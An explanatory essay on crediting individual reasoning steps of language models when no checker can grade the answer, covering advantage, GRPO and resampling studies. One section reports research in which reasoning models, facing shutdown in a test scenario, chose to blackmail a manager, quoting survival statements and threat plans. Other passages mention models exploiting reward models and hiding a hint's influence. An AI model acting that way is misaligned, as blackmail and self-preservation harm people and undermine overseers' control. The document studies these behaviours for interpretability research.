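# Crediting reasoning steps in AI models when no checker can grade the answer

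## What it means to credit a step, and what a checker supplies

Many large language models (programs that produce text) now write out their working before they answer. They set up the problem, try an approach, check it, sometimes drop it, and then state a conclusion. This working is called the model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical trace at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a grade-school arithmetic problem, and at 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics. An agent, a model that works through tools over many turns, can use several hundred thousand.

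A step in a reasoning trace may be a sentence, a paragraph or, for an agent, one turn. Where to divide the trace is partly a matter of convenience. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split the trace at each blank line. Even small models then produced dozens of steps per answer, and hundreds to more than a thousand in their longer "thinking" mode.

Credit assignment means dividing responsibility for a final score among the steps that led to it. The score comes from an outcome measure, which turns a finished answer into a number or a label. In much of mathematics and programming, the outcome measure can be a checker, a procedure that reliably determines whether an answer is right. Career advice, poems and moral dilemmas have no checker, so crediting steps there requires a proxy outcome, a score that stands in for the quality that matters. The choice of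 proxy affects which steps appear important.

### Value and advantage

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by trial and reward, has standard quantities for this. Take a prompt x and a trace with steps a₁, a₂, and so on. The state s just before a step is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. Let r be the outcome score, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then:

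V(s) = E[r | s]

Q(s, a) = E[r | s, a]

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value V(s) is the expected score if the model continues from s. Q(s, a) is the expected score if it continues after adding step a. The advantage of the step, A(s, a), is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose a model continuing from some point reaches the right answer 30 times in 50, so the value there is 0.6. If it reaches the right answer 45 times in 50 after the next step of the original trace is added, Q is 0.9 and the step has an advantage of 0.3. A step that lowers the expected score has a negative advantage.

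Du and colleagues give an example from a competition geometry problem. At step 220 the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and at step 305 "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both look to a reader like a moment of doubt followed by a check. The researchers measured their effects by resampling, which means having the model rewrite the rest of its trace many times from each step. Step 220 did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. Step 305, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of a single point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

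The figure depends on what counts as success. Du and colleagues count an answer as a success either if it is correct or if it matches the one the model originally gave. They call the advantage under the matching rule self-advantage, and computing it requires only a comparison between two answers, with no checker. In the geometry trace the original answer was correct, so both definitions give the same number. When a trace ends in a mistake, the step that commits the model to that mistake has a positive self-advantage but a negative advantage for correctness.

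The advantages in a trace also sum to the final score minus the value at the start, because each advantage is the value after a step minus the value before it, and the value after one step is the value before the next. *OPPO* (2026), a paper on crediting single tokens, treats that sum as a budget to distribute. If a model solves a certain problem one time in four, the value at the start is 0.25. When it succeeds, with a score of 1, the advantages of its steps sum to 0.75, though some may be negative.

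A step with zero advantage can still be necessary to the argument. Du and colleagues consider a model that evaluates a logical expression piece by piece and is strong enough to get it right from any point. Each piece is necessary, but its advantage is zero because the model would have supplied it anyway. Zhang warns more generally against using the word "credit" for a step's predictive value, its plausibility and its causal contribution without distinguishing them. Changing the checker, or the alternative the step is compared with, also changes the quantity being measured. A step's importance is therefore defined only for a given model and outcome measure.

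Researchers who interpret models want these figures to learn which parts of the text contributed to the answer. Many now ask a judge, a second language model, to read the trace and identify those parts, but the geometry example shows that the wording may offer little evidence of which steps helped. Developers want to reinforce the steps that helped and not the padding. The figures also matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer, since a long deliberation can look like the cause of a conclusion that was likely from the start. In the mathematics tests of Du and colleagues, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family was more likely than not to end up correct at every point of the trace in 61% of its responses with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. In those responses, no single step turned a probable failure into a success.

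### How training uses the checker

Measuring advantage takes a lot of grading. Sampling fifty continuations from each of 300 points in a single trace produces 15,000 finished answers. A program can grade them all quickly and by the same standard, which no panel of readers could do.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the checkers used to train a well-known reasoning model. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler could run the model's code against test cases. In this part of the training, the company avoided learned reward models, which predict a score instead of computing it by a rule, because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

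The method that turned these scores into training was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and each answer gets a score. The advantage of answer i is its score relative to the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here std is the standard deviation. DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 16 answers. If four are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

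"Advantage" here means how an answer compares with the others in its group, a slight shift from the earlier sense of what a step adds. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) connect the two meanings in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The group mean estimates V at the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the numerator of the formula is roughly the final score minus the starting value, which is the total the steps add. By default, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive insight or to filler. The paper also points out that when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

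Uniform credit is wrong about individual steps. Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) observe in *DRACO* that agents' successful attempts contain redundant or lucky steps, and that their failed attempts contain mostly correct steps. Mishra and colleagues call uniform credit a credit assignment failure, but their own derivation suggests a milder reading. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, the uniform signal points, on average over many samples, in the same direction as one built from the true advantage of each token. For example, if a stock phrase appears equally often in good and bad answers, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it. The drawback is noise, and there can be a lot of it. Among the mathematics responses of a small model with thinking mode off, Du and colleagues could confidently identify only 1.8% of steps as changing the chance of the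 final answer by more than ten percentage points.

Zhang thinks the crude approximation works for shorter traces but becomes less and less informative for agents, where one wrong tool call at turn three gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. GRPO does not strictly require this approximation. *DeepSeekMath* already included a variant in which a process reward model scores each step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) covers later methods, including one that cuts the answer into segments and gives each its own advantage. However, dividing the score more finely helps only if the score is a good measure of the outcome.

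### Why a checker may be missing

Gandhi and colleagues say that building a checker for customer-support or open-ended research agents is often as hard as doing the task. The difficulty can have quite different causes.

Some tasks are open-ended, meaning that they have many different good answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) gives the example of the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which has at least 200 known proofs. When asked ten times for a proof, leading models gave only Euclid's. A grader that compared each proof with Euclid's would reward the models for repeating it and fail every other valid proof. A checker can still work when there are many good answers. For example, a unit test passes any program that behaves correctly, however it is written. Checking becomes difficult when nobody can write down what the good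 answers have in common. A request to recommend a good book, another example from the paper, leaves out the reader's age, interests and language, all of which affect what counts as a good answer. People also do not always agree on which requests are open-ended. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested its collection of open-ended user queries by showing 100 of them to three people each. A majority called 89 of the queries open-ended, and every query was called open-ended by at least one person.

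Advice is hard to check because its quality shows only later in someone's life, if at all. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of this group reported having followed its advice, as did about 60% of a control group who had only chatted with it about hobbies. The advice had no lasting effect on well-being beyond that of the hobby chat. This is about as good as evidence on advice gets, but it still could not serve as a checker. A trial yields an average over hundreds of people, whereas step credit needs a score for each answer, including each of 50 alternative endings to the same trace, and no one will follow all 50 to see how they turn out.

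Other tasks are value-laden. Competent people disagree about what is good even when they have the same facts, so waiting does not settle the answer. Kirsten and colleagues say that the validity of an answer to a factual question depends on correctness, while for a normative question it may depend on values or social norms. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise counts ethical deliberation among the tasks with no ground truth to check against. Researchers can still get a usable label by choosing cases where people agree. Du and colleagues tested a model on anecdotes from Scruples, a collection of community ethical judgments, and picked ones where the community strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. This selection leaves out the anecdotes that divide people, where a reader might most want to see what influenced the model's answer.

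### A friend's start-up

One ordinary request raises all of these difficulties at once. A user asks whether to leave a salaried job for a friend's start-up. In a five-step trace, the model restates the question, notes that the user's savings would cover six weeks, considers how working together could affect the friendship, adds a reassuring summary, and makes a recommendation.

Staying, going, or going once the company can pay a wage could each be sound advice here. After a year, people might know how the choice turned out, but not how the alternative would have. Sensible people also differ over how much security a friendship or an adventure is worth. Requests like this are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a sample of a million conversations with its chatbot and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance, 26% of them about work and careers.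 Anthropic's examples of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, include a chatbot agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". It also says that how to measure good guidance is still an open question, and that what people did afterwards cannot be seen in transcripts.

Grading the recommendation alone might not be enough, either. In its research on disempowerment, Anthropic uses the example of a person deciding whether to quit their job. In its account, a conversation can harm that person by leaving them with less accurate beliefs, shifting their value judgments away from the ones they actually hold, or leading them to act against their own values. The reassuring summary could cause some of these harms whatever the model recommended.

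With a checker, we could easily measure what the sentence about savings contributed. We would have the model finish its answer many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it, then compare how often it is right. Here we have no checker to identify the right answers. DeepSeek-AI had the same problem when training its model on general requests. It used learned reward models for these requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead the model to exploit them. It also named writing as a task for which a reliable reward model is hard to build.

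*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reviews several signals that researchers have used in place of formal verification. The main ones are the model's own original decision, agreement among its answers, a reference answer written in advance, human judgment, reward models that predict which answers people prefer, and judges that grade against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

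## Rerunning the model to see which step moved its decision

The easiest substitute for a checker is the model's own answer. Nobody can say for certain whether the user with six weeks of savings should keep the salaried job, but if the model recommended staying, anyone can tell whether a second attempt recommends the same. Self-advantage uses only that comparison, so it measures what moved the model towards its recommendation, regardless of whether the recommendation was good.

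### Cutting, rerunning and comparing

Suppose we want to know how the sentence about savings affected the model's recommendation. We cut the trace just before that sentence, keeping the user's question and the one earlier step, and let the model write the rest 100 times, with the usual randomness in its choice of words. Then we put the sentence back, cut the trace just after it, and let the model continue another 100 times. We label the final recommendation in each of the 200 attempts "stay", "go" or "wait until the company can pay", and compare the two sets of labels.

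Labelling an answer is trivial when the model has to finish with yes or no. Free-form advice needs a reader to label it, and that reader may be another language model. This reintroduces a judge, but labelling is easier than grading because it is usually clear which recommendation an answer makes, even when it is hard to tell whether the recommendation is good.

There are two common ways to put a number on the comparison. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, look at the whole spread of answers. Let p(a) be the share of reruns that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p′(a) the share when the model is free to write something else in its place. Their basic measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

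D(p′ ‖ p) = Σₐ p′(a) · log [ p′(a) / p(a) ]

The divergence is zero when the two spreads are identical and grows as they move apart. It has a practical flaw, which is that many reruns from before the sentence simply produce the same sentence again in slightly different words, and those reruns reveal little about what the sentence does. Bogdan and colleagues therefore throw them out. Writing S for the original sentence and T for its replacement, they define counterfactual importance as

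D( p′(a | T differs in meaning from S) ‖ p(a) )

Two sentences count as different in meaning if the similarity between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the sentences) is below the median for the dataset.

The other way is the signed advantage from the previous section, which follows one answer only.

Self-advantage and KL divergence can disagree. Suppose 50% of reruns say "stay", 30% "go" and 20% "wait" before a certain step, and 50%, 10% and 40% after it. If the original answer was "stay", the step's self-advantage is zero, but its KL divergence is about 0.19 because probability has moved from "go" to "wait". Du and colleagues object that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the KL measure. They also object that it has no sign, so a large value does not show whether the step pushed the model towards its answer or away from it. The missing sign is a real drawback,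 but the first objection seems weaker for advice than for mathematics, where all wrong answers are equally useless. A user weighing a friend's offer would want to know that a step had moved the model from "go" towards "wait".

Both measures are slow because the model must finish its reasoning every time. Earlier researchers often saved time by interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer. This shortcut misses the effect of a key step in one problem that Bogdan and colleagues studied, which asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits, but the model first calculated 20 by counting four bits for each of the five digits. Its chance of ending up right fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, when it proposed converting the number to decimal and then to binary. A forced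 answer at sentence 13 shows no such jump, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

The choice between forced answers and full reruns also affected the overall results. Bogdan and colleagues examined 20 traces on ten hard mathematics problems, rerunning the model 100 times per sentence. With forced answers, the sentences that mattered most were calculations. With full reruns, they were plans and moments of doubt or backtracking, which often already determined the calculations that followed.

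### How many reruns it takes

A share estimated from a limited number of reruns is noisy, and the difference between two such shares is noisier. If the true shares on either side of a step are p₁ and p₂, and there are n reruns on each side, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

With 50 reruns on each side and both shares near 0.5, the standard error of the difference between the shares is √(0.005 + 0.005) = 0.1. A step with no effect will then appear to shift the outcome by 0.2 or more about one time in twenty, which gives around 15 false positives in a trace of 300 such steps.

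Du and colleagues calculate that a comparison of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 392 reruns at each point, or nearly 118,000 finished answers for a 300-step trace. They avoid needing so many by pooling reruns across steps. If the value stays level over a stretch of 25 steps, the 50 reruns at each step can be combined into 1,250 samples of the same value, which makes it possible to detect a jump of 0.1 at the end of the stretch.

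Du and colleagues first divide the trace into level stretches using PELT, a standard algorithm for finding changepoints in a series. PELT finds the division that best fits the counts, with a penalty for each extra boundary so that noise alone rarely creates one. They set the penalty by simulation, so that at most 2% of perfectly flat traces would get any boundary. They then examine each boundary separately and call the step there consequential only if the probability that the jump exceeds 0.1 is at least 95% and the data place the jump at that single step. For self-advantage, 7,563 of 17,310 boundaries met both conditions, with a median jump of about 0.31.

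To test whether the labels reflected real effects, the researchers randomly split the reruns into two halves, picked out steps using one half and looked for the same effects in the other. Between 97% and 99% of the steps replicated, compared with only 10% to 36% when they tested each pair of neighbouring points separately. In a chart of step importance based on a few dozen reruns per step, with no pooling, most of the small bumps are probably noise.

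The method's weak point is its assumption that value moves in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady climb spread over five steps, the method credited the whole climb to one step 81% of the time. They found signs of such climbs in 4% to 13% of real traces, depending on the model, and most often in thinking mode. All of those traces were mathematical. Gradual movement could well be more common in a trace about someone's career, where many considerations add up and none is decisive.

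### Steps the model would have taken anyway

A step can be logically necessary and still have an advantage of zero, as with the pieces of the logical expression in the previous section. Du and colleagues prove a small formula that shows why. Let π be the probability that the model writes step a at this point, Q the value after that step, and Q̄ the average value after any other step it might have written. The value before the step is a weighted average of the two:

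V = πQ + (1 − π)Q̄

Subtracting this from Q gives the advantage:

A = Q − V = (1 − π)(Q − Q̄)

The first bracket is how unlikely the model was to write the step, and the second is how much the step matters compared with leaving it out. Suppose the model mentions the user's savings in 90% of reruns, and recommends staying 80% of the time when it does but only 30% of the time when it doesn't. Mentioning the savings then raises the probability of recommending staying by 0.5. But the value before the sentence is already 0.75, so the sentence's advantage is only 0.05, too small for the changepoint method to flag as consequential. The most obvious and relevant consideration in the trace gets almost no credit because the model was so likely to mention it.

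Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Du and colleagues defend it because the step does not change what one would predict about the answer. It is also reasonable for someone trying to reinforce useful steps, because a step the model nearly always takes hardly needs reinforcing. But a user asking what the advice was based on would want the 0.5. Counterfactual importance comes closer to that, but it becomes unreliable in these cases because, if 90 of 100 reruns mention the savings, only ten show what happens otherwise. Du and colleagues did not test the leave-one-out version in the second bracket, partly because it is hard to decide when two steps are really different.

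Another difficulty is that an idea the model skips at one point may turn up three sentences later. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations (2026)* reports that deleting or altering one step at a time, with the rest of the chain left in place, revealed little about importance. The paper's explanation is that reasoning chains are redundant, so the model can recover the answer from the other steps.

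To deal with this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, remove a sentence and let the model continue. If a sentence with a similar meaning appears later, they cut the new trace there and let the model continue again, repeating this until the idea stops coming back. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience. They then compute a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same KL formula as before, but the comparison group includes only reruns in which nothing resembling the sentence appears at that point or later.

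Macar and colleagues ran their main test on a scenario that Anthropic researchers had devised to see whether models would resort to blackmail. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional consulting firm. Emails in the inbox show that a manager named Kyle will wipe Alex at five o'clock and is having an affair. Macar's team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 reruns per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

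Lines in the traces such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on the stricter counterfactual measure, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003, although they read naturally as the motive. On the ordinary measure, they scored about the same as every other kind of sentence. They were also the easiest to remove, lasting between about one and four rounds. Sentences that formed a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle and threaten exposure, were harder to remove and had larger effects. Inserting extra declarations about survival hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

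The result for plans may exaggerate their importance, because a rerun in which no sentence anywhere resembles "threaten to expose the affair" is almost by definition a rerun without blackmail. Selecting such reruns will make planning sentences look important whether or not they caused the blackmail. The result for self-preservation is more reliable, because the same selection would tend to exaggerate any effect, and there was still almost none.

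The result still does not show that self-preservation played no part. Every rerun kept the prompt, which included an instruction to consider what the model's situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. A self-preservation motive could come from the prompt or from the model's internal processing, without depending on any particular sentence. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding that is suggestive but not definitive. It does undermine the assumption that a model's stated reason is what drove its decision.

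### Sentences the model could have written itself

A researcher can write the replacement instead of letting the model choose it, which takes less compute and gives more control. For example, a researcher could insert "Actually, I'm not sure about this" to test whether doubt would change the career advice.

Altering a step and checking the final answer can mislead, because models often detect the alteration. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing (2026)* gives an example in which the original step has someone with five apples buying three more, for a total of eight. The altered step says seven more, for a total of twelve. The model may continue with twelve, correct the seven back to three, or continue with eight without mentioning the change. The final answer shows that the model was using the step in the first case only. In the second case the model clearly read the step, but a researcher who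 checked only the final answer would conclude that the step had no influence.

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a master's project at Brown University, counted how often each happens. They planted errors in the written working of an OpenAI model that was adding three-digit numbers, then let it continue. In the 60 continuations they read by hand, the model openly corrected the error 73% of the time and followed it through to a wrong answer 3% of the time. In the rest, it reached the right answer without acknowledging the mistake, sometimes by inventing an extra step to make the numbers work. The researchers also made the change inside the network, at different layers. When they changed the middle layers, the model's result usually changed to match. When they changed the earliest layers, it mostly kept its original result, which suggests that it was detecting the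 problem early and compensating for it. They conclude that an edit can change the mechanism it is meant to measure.

Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches in the blackmail scenario and in one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing things such as doubt, ethical concern, a pause or a possible alternative. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces or other models. For the rest, they sampled many continuations from the model at the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. The sentences from outside mostly had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. The model's own sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

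They also looked at what the model did immediately after each insertion, and here the contrast is less clean:

| Task | Source of the sentence | Model ignored it | Model changed its plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Model's own | 11.4% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Model's own | 7.1% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 64.7% |
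| Mathematics | Model's own | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences changed the plan nearly as often as the model's own did, so the difference must lie largely in whether the change lasted. In mathematics, the model was less likely to ignore handwritten sentences than its own. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context. That seems plausible, since "check the sign" means the same thing in any proof, while "is this really the right approach?" depends on what the approach was. Advice depends on context more like the blackmail scenario than like algebra, so handwritten edits are likely to understate how much the steps in its reasoning influence the outcome.

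### An interview and a verdict

Hiring is closer than blackmail to what people actually ask of models, and it also has no checker. In the same paper, Macar and colleagues had a small Qwen model decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level job in information technology. They chose eight résumés on which the model's decisions varied between runs, with an average of about 46% in favor of an interview, and changed the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They generated 500 traces for each version of each résumé.

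They reran each sentence once instead of 100 times. They then grouped sentences with similar meanings across all the traces for a résumé, and averaged the change in the rate of yes answers within each group. This pools reruns across many traces, whereas Du and colleagues pool them along a single trace. The method takes little compute and shows how a kind of sentence usually affects the answer, but not how it did so in any given trace.

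Versions of the sentence "But the question is whether to interview" helped applicants most consistently, raising the chance of a yes by as much as 7.5 percentage points, apparently because they reminded the model that it was deciding on an interview and not a hire. On one résumé, noting that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance by 5.9 points. Most effects were much smaller, and some were not what the wording suggests. "So maybe he's overqualified" slightly raised the chance of an interview on four of the eight résumés. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always came before a no, but it had a tiny effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

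The analysis also helped explain a bias that no single trace would reveal. Sentences that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to favour an interview, though the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate statistical model that did not rely on resampling attributed about 78% of the gap between the two groups to differences in which sentences appeared. The AI model almost never mentions race or sex in such traces, but its mix of ordinary remarks differs slightly between the groups.

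In a smaller, five-day project at the end of ARENA, an AI safety training programme, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz applied the techniques of *Thought Anchors* to criminal cases that a language model had invented. In one, police find 47 grams of cocaine in the flat of a man who says it was all for personal use. Of 92 cases, 18 were ambiguous, meaning the model returned between three and seven guilty verdicts in ten tries. In these cases, the sentences that changed the verdict mostly recalled facts of the case. Plans and expressions of doubt, which had the most influence in mathematics, mattered less.

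The students' explanation is that a verdict depends on assembling many facts, whereas a proof depends on choosing an approach. The same could easily be true of advice, where the six weeks of savings is a fact and not a plan. But fact recall was also among the most common kinds of sentence in these traces, so it had more chances to supply the influential ones. The students also found little overlap between their measures of importance, though they used different models for different measures. Their study is little more than a hint that results from mathematics may not carry over.

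### When the prompt has already settled the answer

Du and colleagues ran a similar test on moral judgments. They asked a small Qwen model to judge 100 Scruples anecdotes in which the community had found the author to be in the wrong, and reran the model 50 times at each step. At least one step was consequential in 58% of the responses. That share fell to 15% when they added a sentence to the prompt saying that an expert sided with the author and inviting the model's own opinion.

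The expert's opinion also raised the number of cases in which the model said that the author was not in the wrong, from 37 of 100 to 95. The traces were only slightly shorter, averaging 16 steps instead of 19, and in them the model still weighed intentions, consequences and other people's feelings. But in most traces the outcome was nearly certain from the start, so this weighing could have little effect. The drop in consequential steps was similar in the cases where the model had already agreed with the expert before seeing the opinion. Du and colleagues note that in the five cases where the model did not adopt the expert's view, its traces had about as many consequential steps as before, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

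The reasoning a model writes after a cue can itself push the model toward the cued answer, as an experiment by Macar and colleagues showed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 traces, one per question, in which the model had given the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each trace to a copy of the prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. Each sentence carried a little of the hint's influence. One sign of this influence was that the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces.

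The two findings are consistent because the experiments used different prompts. When the expert's opinion stayed in the prompt, it was enough to produce the answer, so a step in the trace added nothing. Once that opinion was removed, the same kind of step could produce the answer by itself. A step's credit therefore depends on what the rerun leaves in the prompt, as well as on the model and the outcome. For example, if a user writes "I'm pretty sure I should quit, but what do you think?", resampling with that sentence in place may show that no step mattered.

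The student project *counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour* keeps the text of a reasoning trace but changes the prompt. The model had to make a rough estimate of some quantity after the user mentioned a bet with a friend. A high estimate would send money to a good cause and a low one to a bad cause, or the reverse. Earlier research had found that models skew their estimates to favour the good cause. The student took 250 traces from a Qwen model, cut each at five points, and continued each cut trace 25 times under the original prompt, under one with the causes swapped, and under one with no bet.

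The text up to the first cut, a fifth of the way through, accounted for an estimated 88% of the bias, though the model had usually not written down any estimate by then. 147 traces included a statement of which side the answer was meant to fall on, and in 81% of those the statement appeared only after the answer had stopped depending on the bet. As in the blackmail scenario, the stated intention was a poor guide to what had changed the answer. The numbers for individual traces are rough because 25 reruns cannot detect a difference smaller than about 0.3.

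Early commitment seems to be common. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of each answer after every reasoning step, across several families of models. It found that reasoning typically moves from shifting guesses to a stable answer well before it ends, often in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance. In the court cases, though, forced verdicts sometimes flipped in the last few sentences. When a trace does commit early, resampling will give all the credit to the first part and none to a careful discussion of risks at the end, however useful that discussion is to the reader.

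### Moving a decision and improving it

In a trace that ends in a rejection, the remark about Spanish has a positive self-advantage because it made the rejection more likely. An applicant or an auditor would want to know this, but the figure alone doesn't distinguish the remark from a sentence noting that the applicant lacked a required skill. A developer who rewarded steps for their self-advantage would reinforce both. The reward would favour any step that makes the model more certain to reach the answer it was already going to give. Rewarding agreement among the model's answers has the same problem.

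One might hope that a checker would take care of the other half, so that a model trained on right answers would also come to rely on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks, each with a program that scores the answer by rule. They measured two things before and after reinforcement learning. The first, causal importance, asks how much the answer depends on the trace as a whole. They cut the trace after each of its T tokens, forced an answer, and recorded the probability pₖ of the model's final answer after k tokens. The score is the average difference between these probabilities and the one after the full trace:

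CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric version of the KL divergence. The score is near zero if the model's answer is already fixed before it starts to reason. Forced answers undervalue plans when used to divide credit among sentences, but that matters less here because the only question is whether the answer was fixed in advance.

The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the trace contains enough to work out the answer. The researchers deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another language model, once with the original question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if the second model gives the same answer both times.

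In the main experiment, with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, training improved accuracy but lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. The two measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both ended up low, the researchers trained another copy of the model to answer without reasoning first. That copy did about as well, averaging some five points better. On these tasks, the checker had rewarded correct answers, and the model had learned to produce them without relying on its written reasoning.

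Even with a perfect outcome measure, the steps may deserve no credit. If the model could have answered without its trace, any way of dividing the reward among the sentences gives credit to text that did not affect the answer.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. On eight tasks where both measures had collapsed, they trained the model on a few dozen worked explanations from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. With 64 explanations, causal importance after reinforcement learning reached about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without them, and accuracy also rose. The other remedy was to add causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Raising one generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same.

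Both bonuses can be computed without a checker, so a developer could in principle add them when training a model to give advice. But in these experiments, a checker still graded the answers and supplied the rest of the reward. Without it, a bonus for causal importance would reward any reasoning that influenced the recommendation, including bad reasoning that made it worse.

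## How an imperfect outcome measure changes which steps look important

We need to grade the reruns to learn whether a step improved the career advice or only changed it. Without a checker, any grader we use will sometimes be wrong. How much its mistakes distort the credit a step gets depends more on whether the step can influence those mistakes than on how many there are.

### A step's effect on the error

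Let q be the true quality of a finished answer and y the score that the grader gives it. The error is the difference between them, e = y − q, so y = q + e. Because value is an expected score, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, the advantage of a step a taken at state s splits in the same way:

E[y | s, a] − E[y | s] = (E[q | s, a] − E[q | s]) + (E[e | s, a] − E[e | s])

The left side is the step's proxy advantage, meaning its advantage as measured by the grader's scores. It equals the true advantage plus the amount by which the step changes the grader's expected error. This holds whether the error is random or systematic.

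Suppose a grader gives every piece of career advice one point too many out of ten. The extra point cancels when we compare scores from before and after a step, because it is in both. The same is true if the grader scores every answer to this user's question too low, since every rerun starts from the same prompt. Group-based training has similar protection because it subtracts the average score of the answers to one question. A grader can therefore credit steps correctly even if its scores are useless as absolute measures of quality. Random errors that average to zero also cancel, though averaging them out takes more reruns.

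A grading error does not cancel out if the step can change it. If a grader adds a point for a confident tone, a step that makes the answer sound more confident earns up to a point of credit for the tone alone.

On value-laden questions, q depends on one's view of what makes good advice, and so does the grader's error. The same grader could be nearly unbiased by the standards of someone who values security but badly biased by those of someone who values adventure.

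### A grader with steady error rates

Many graders only pass or fail an answer. Let p be the probability that the finished answer is good, t the share of good answers that the grader passes, and f the share of bad answers that it passes. The pass rate is then

t·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (t − f)·p

Suppose a step changes p from p₁ to p₂ and leaves t and f as they were. The standalone f cancels, and we get

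proxy advantage = (t − f)(p₂ − p₁)

The proxy advantage is the true advantage multiplied by t − f, where t is the share of good answers the grader passes and f is the share of bad answers it passes. As long as t is larger than f, each step's advantage keeps its sign and the steps keep their order, but all the effects shrink by the same factor. The error changes with the step because, as more answers become good, the grader wrongly passes fewer bad ones and wrongly fails more good ones. This cancels a fixed fraction of the true gain.

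Realistic values are t = 0.987 and f = 0.304, which Gandhi and colleagues found for a model grading its own work, measured against a stronger judge rather than the truth. The factor t − f is then 0.68, so a step that raises the chance of a good answer by 0.10 appears to raise it by 0.068. The number of reruns needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so this step needs about 2.1 times as many. Detecting a jump of 0.1 required 392 reruns per point in the previous section, and here it requires roughly 840.

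That multiplier assumes the pass rate is about as noisy as the true success rate, which is close enough when half the answers are good. When only one answer in ten is good, the false passes add a lot of noise and the multiplier is about 5.6. A lenient grader therefore does the most harm on hard questions.

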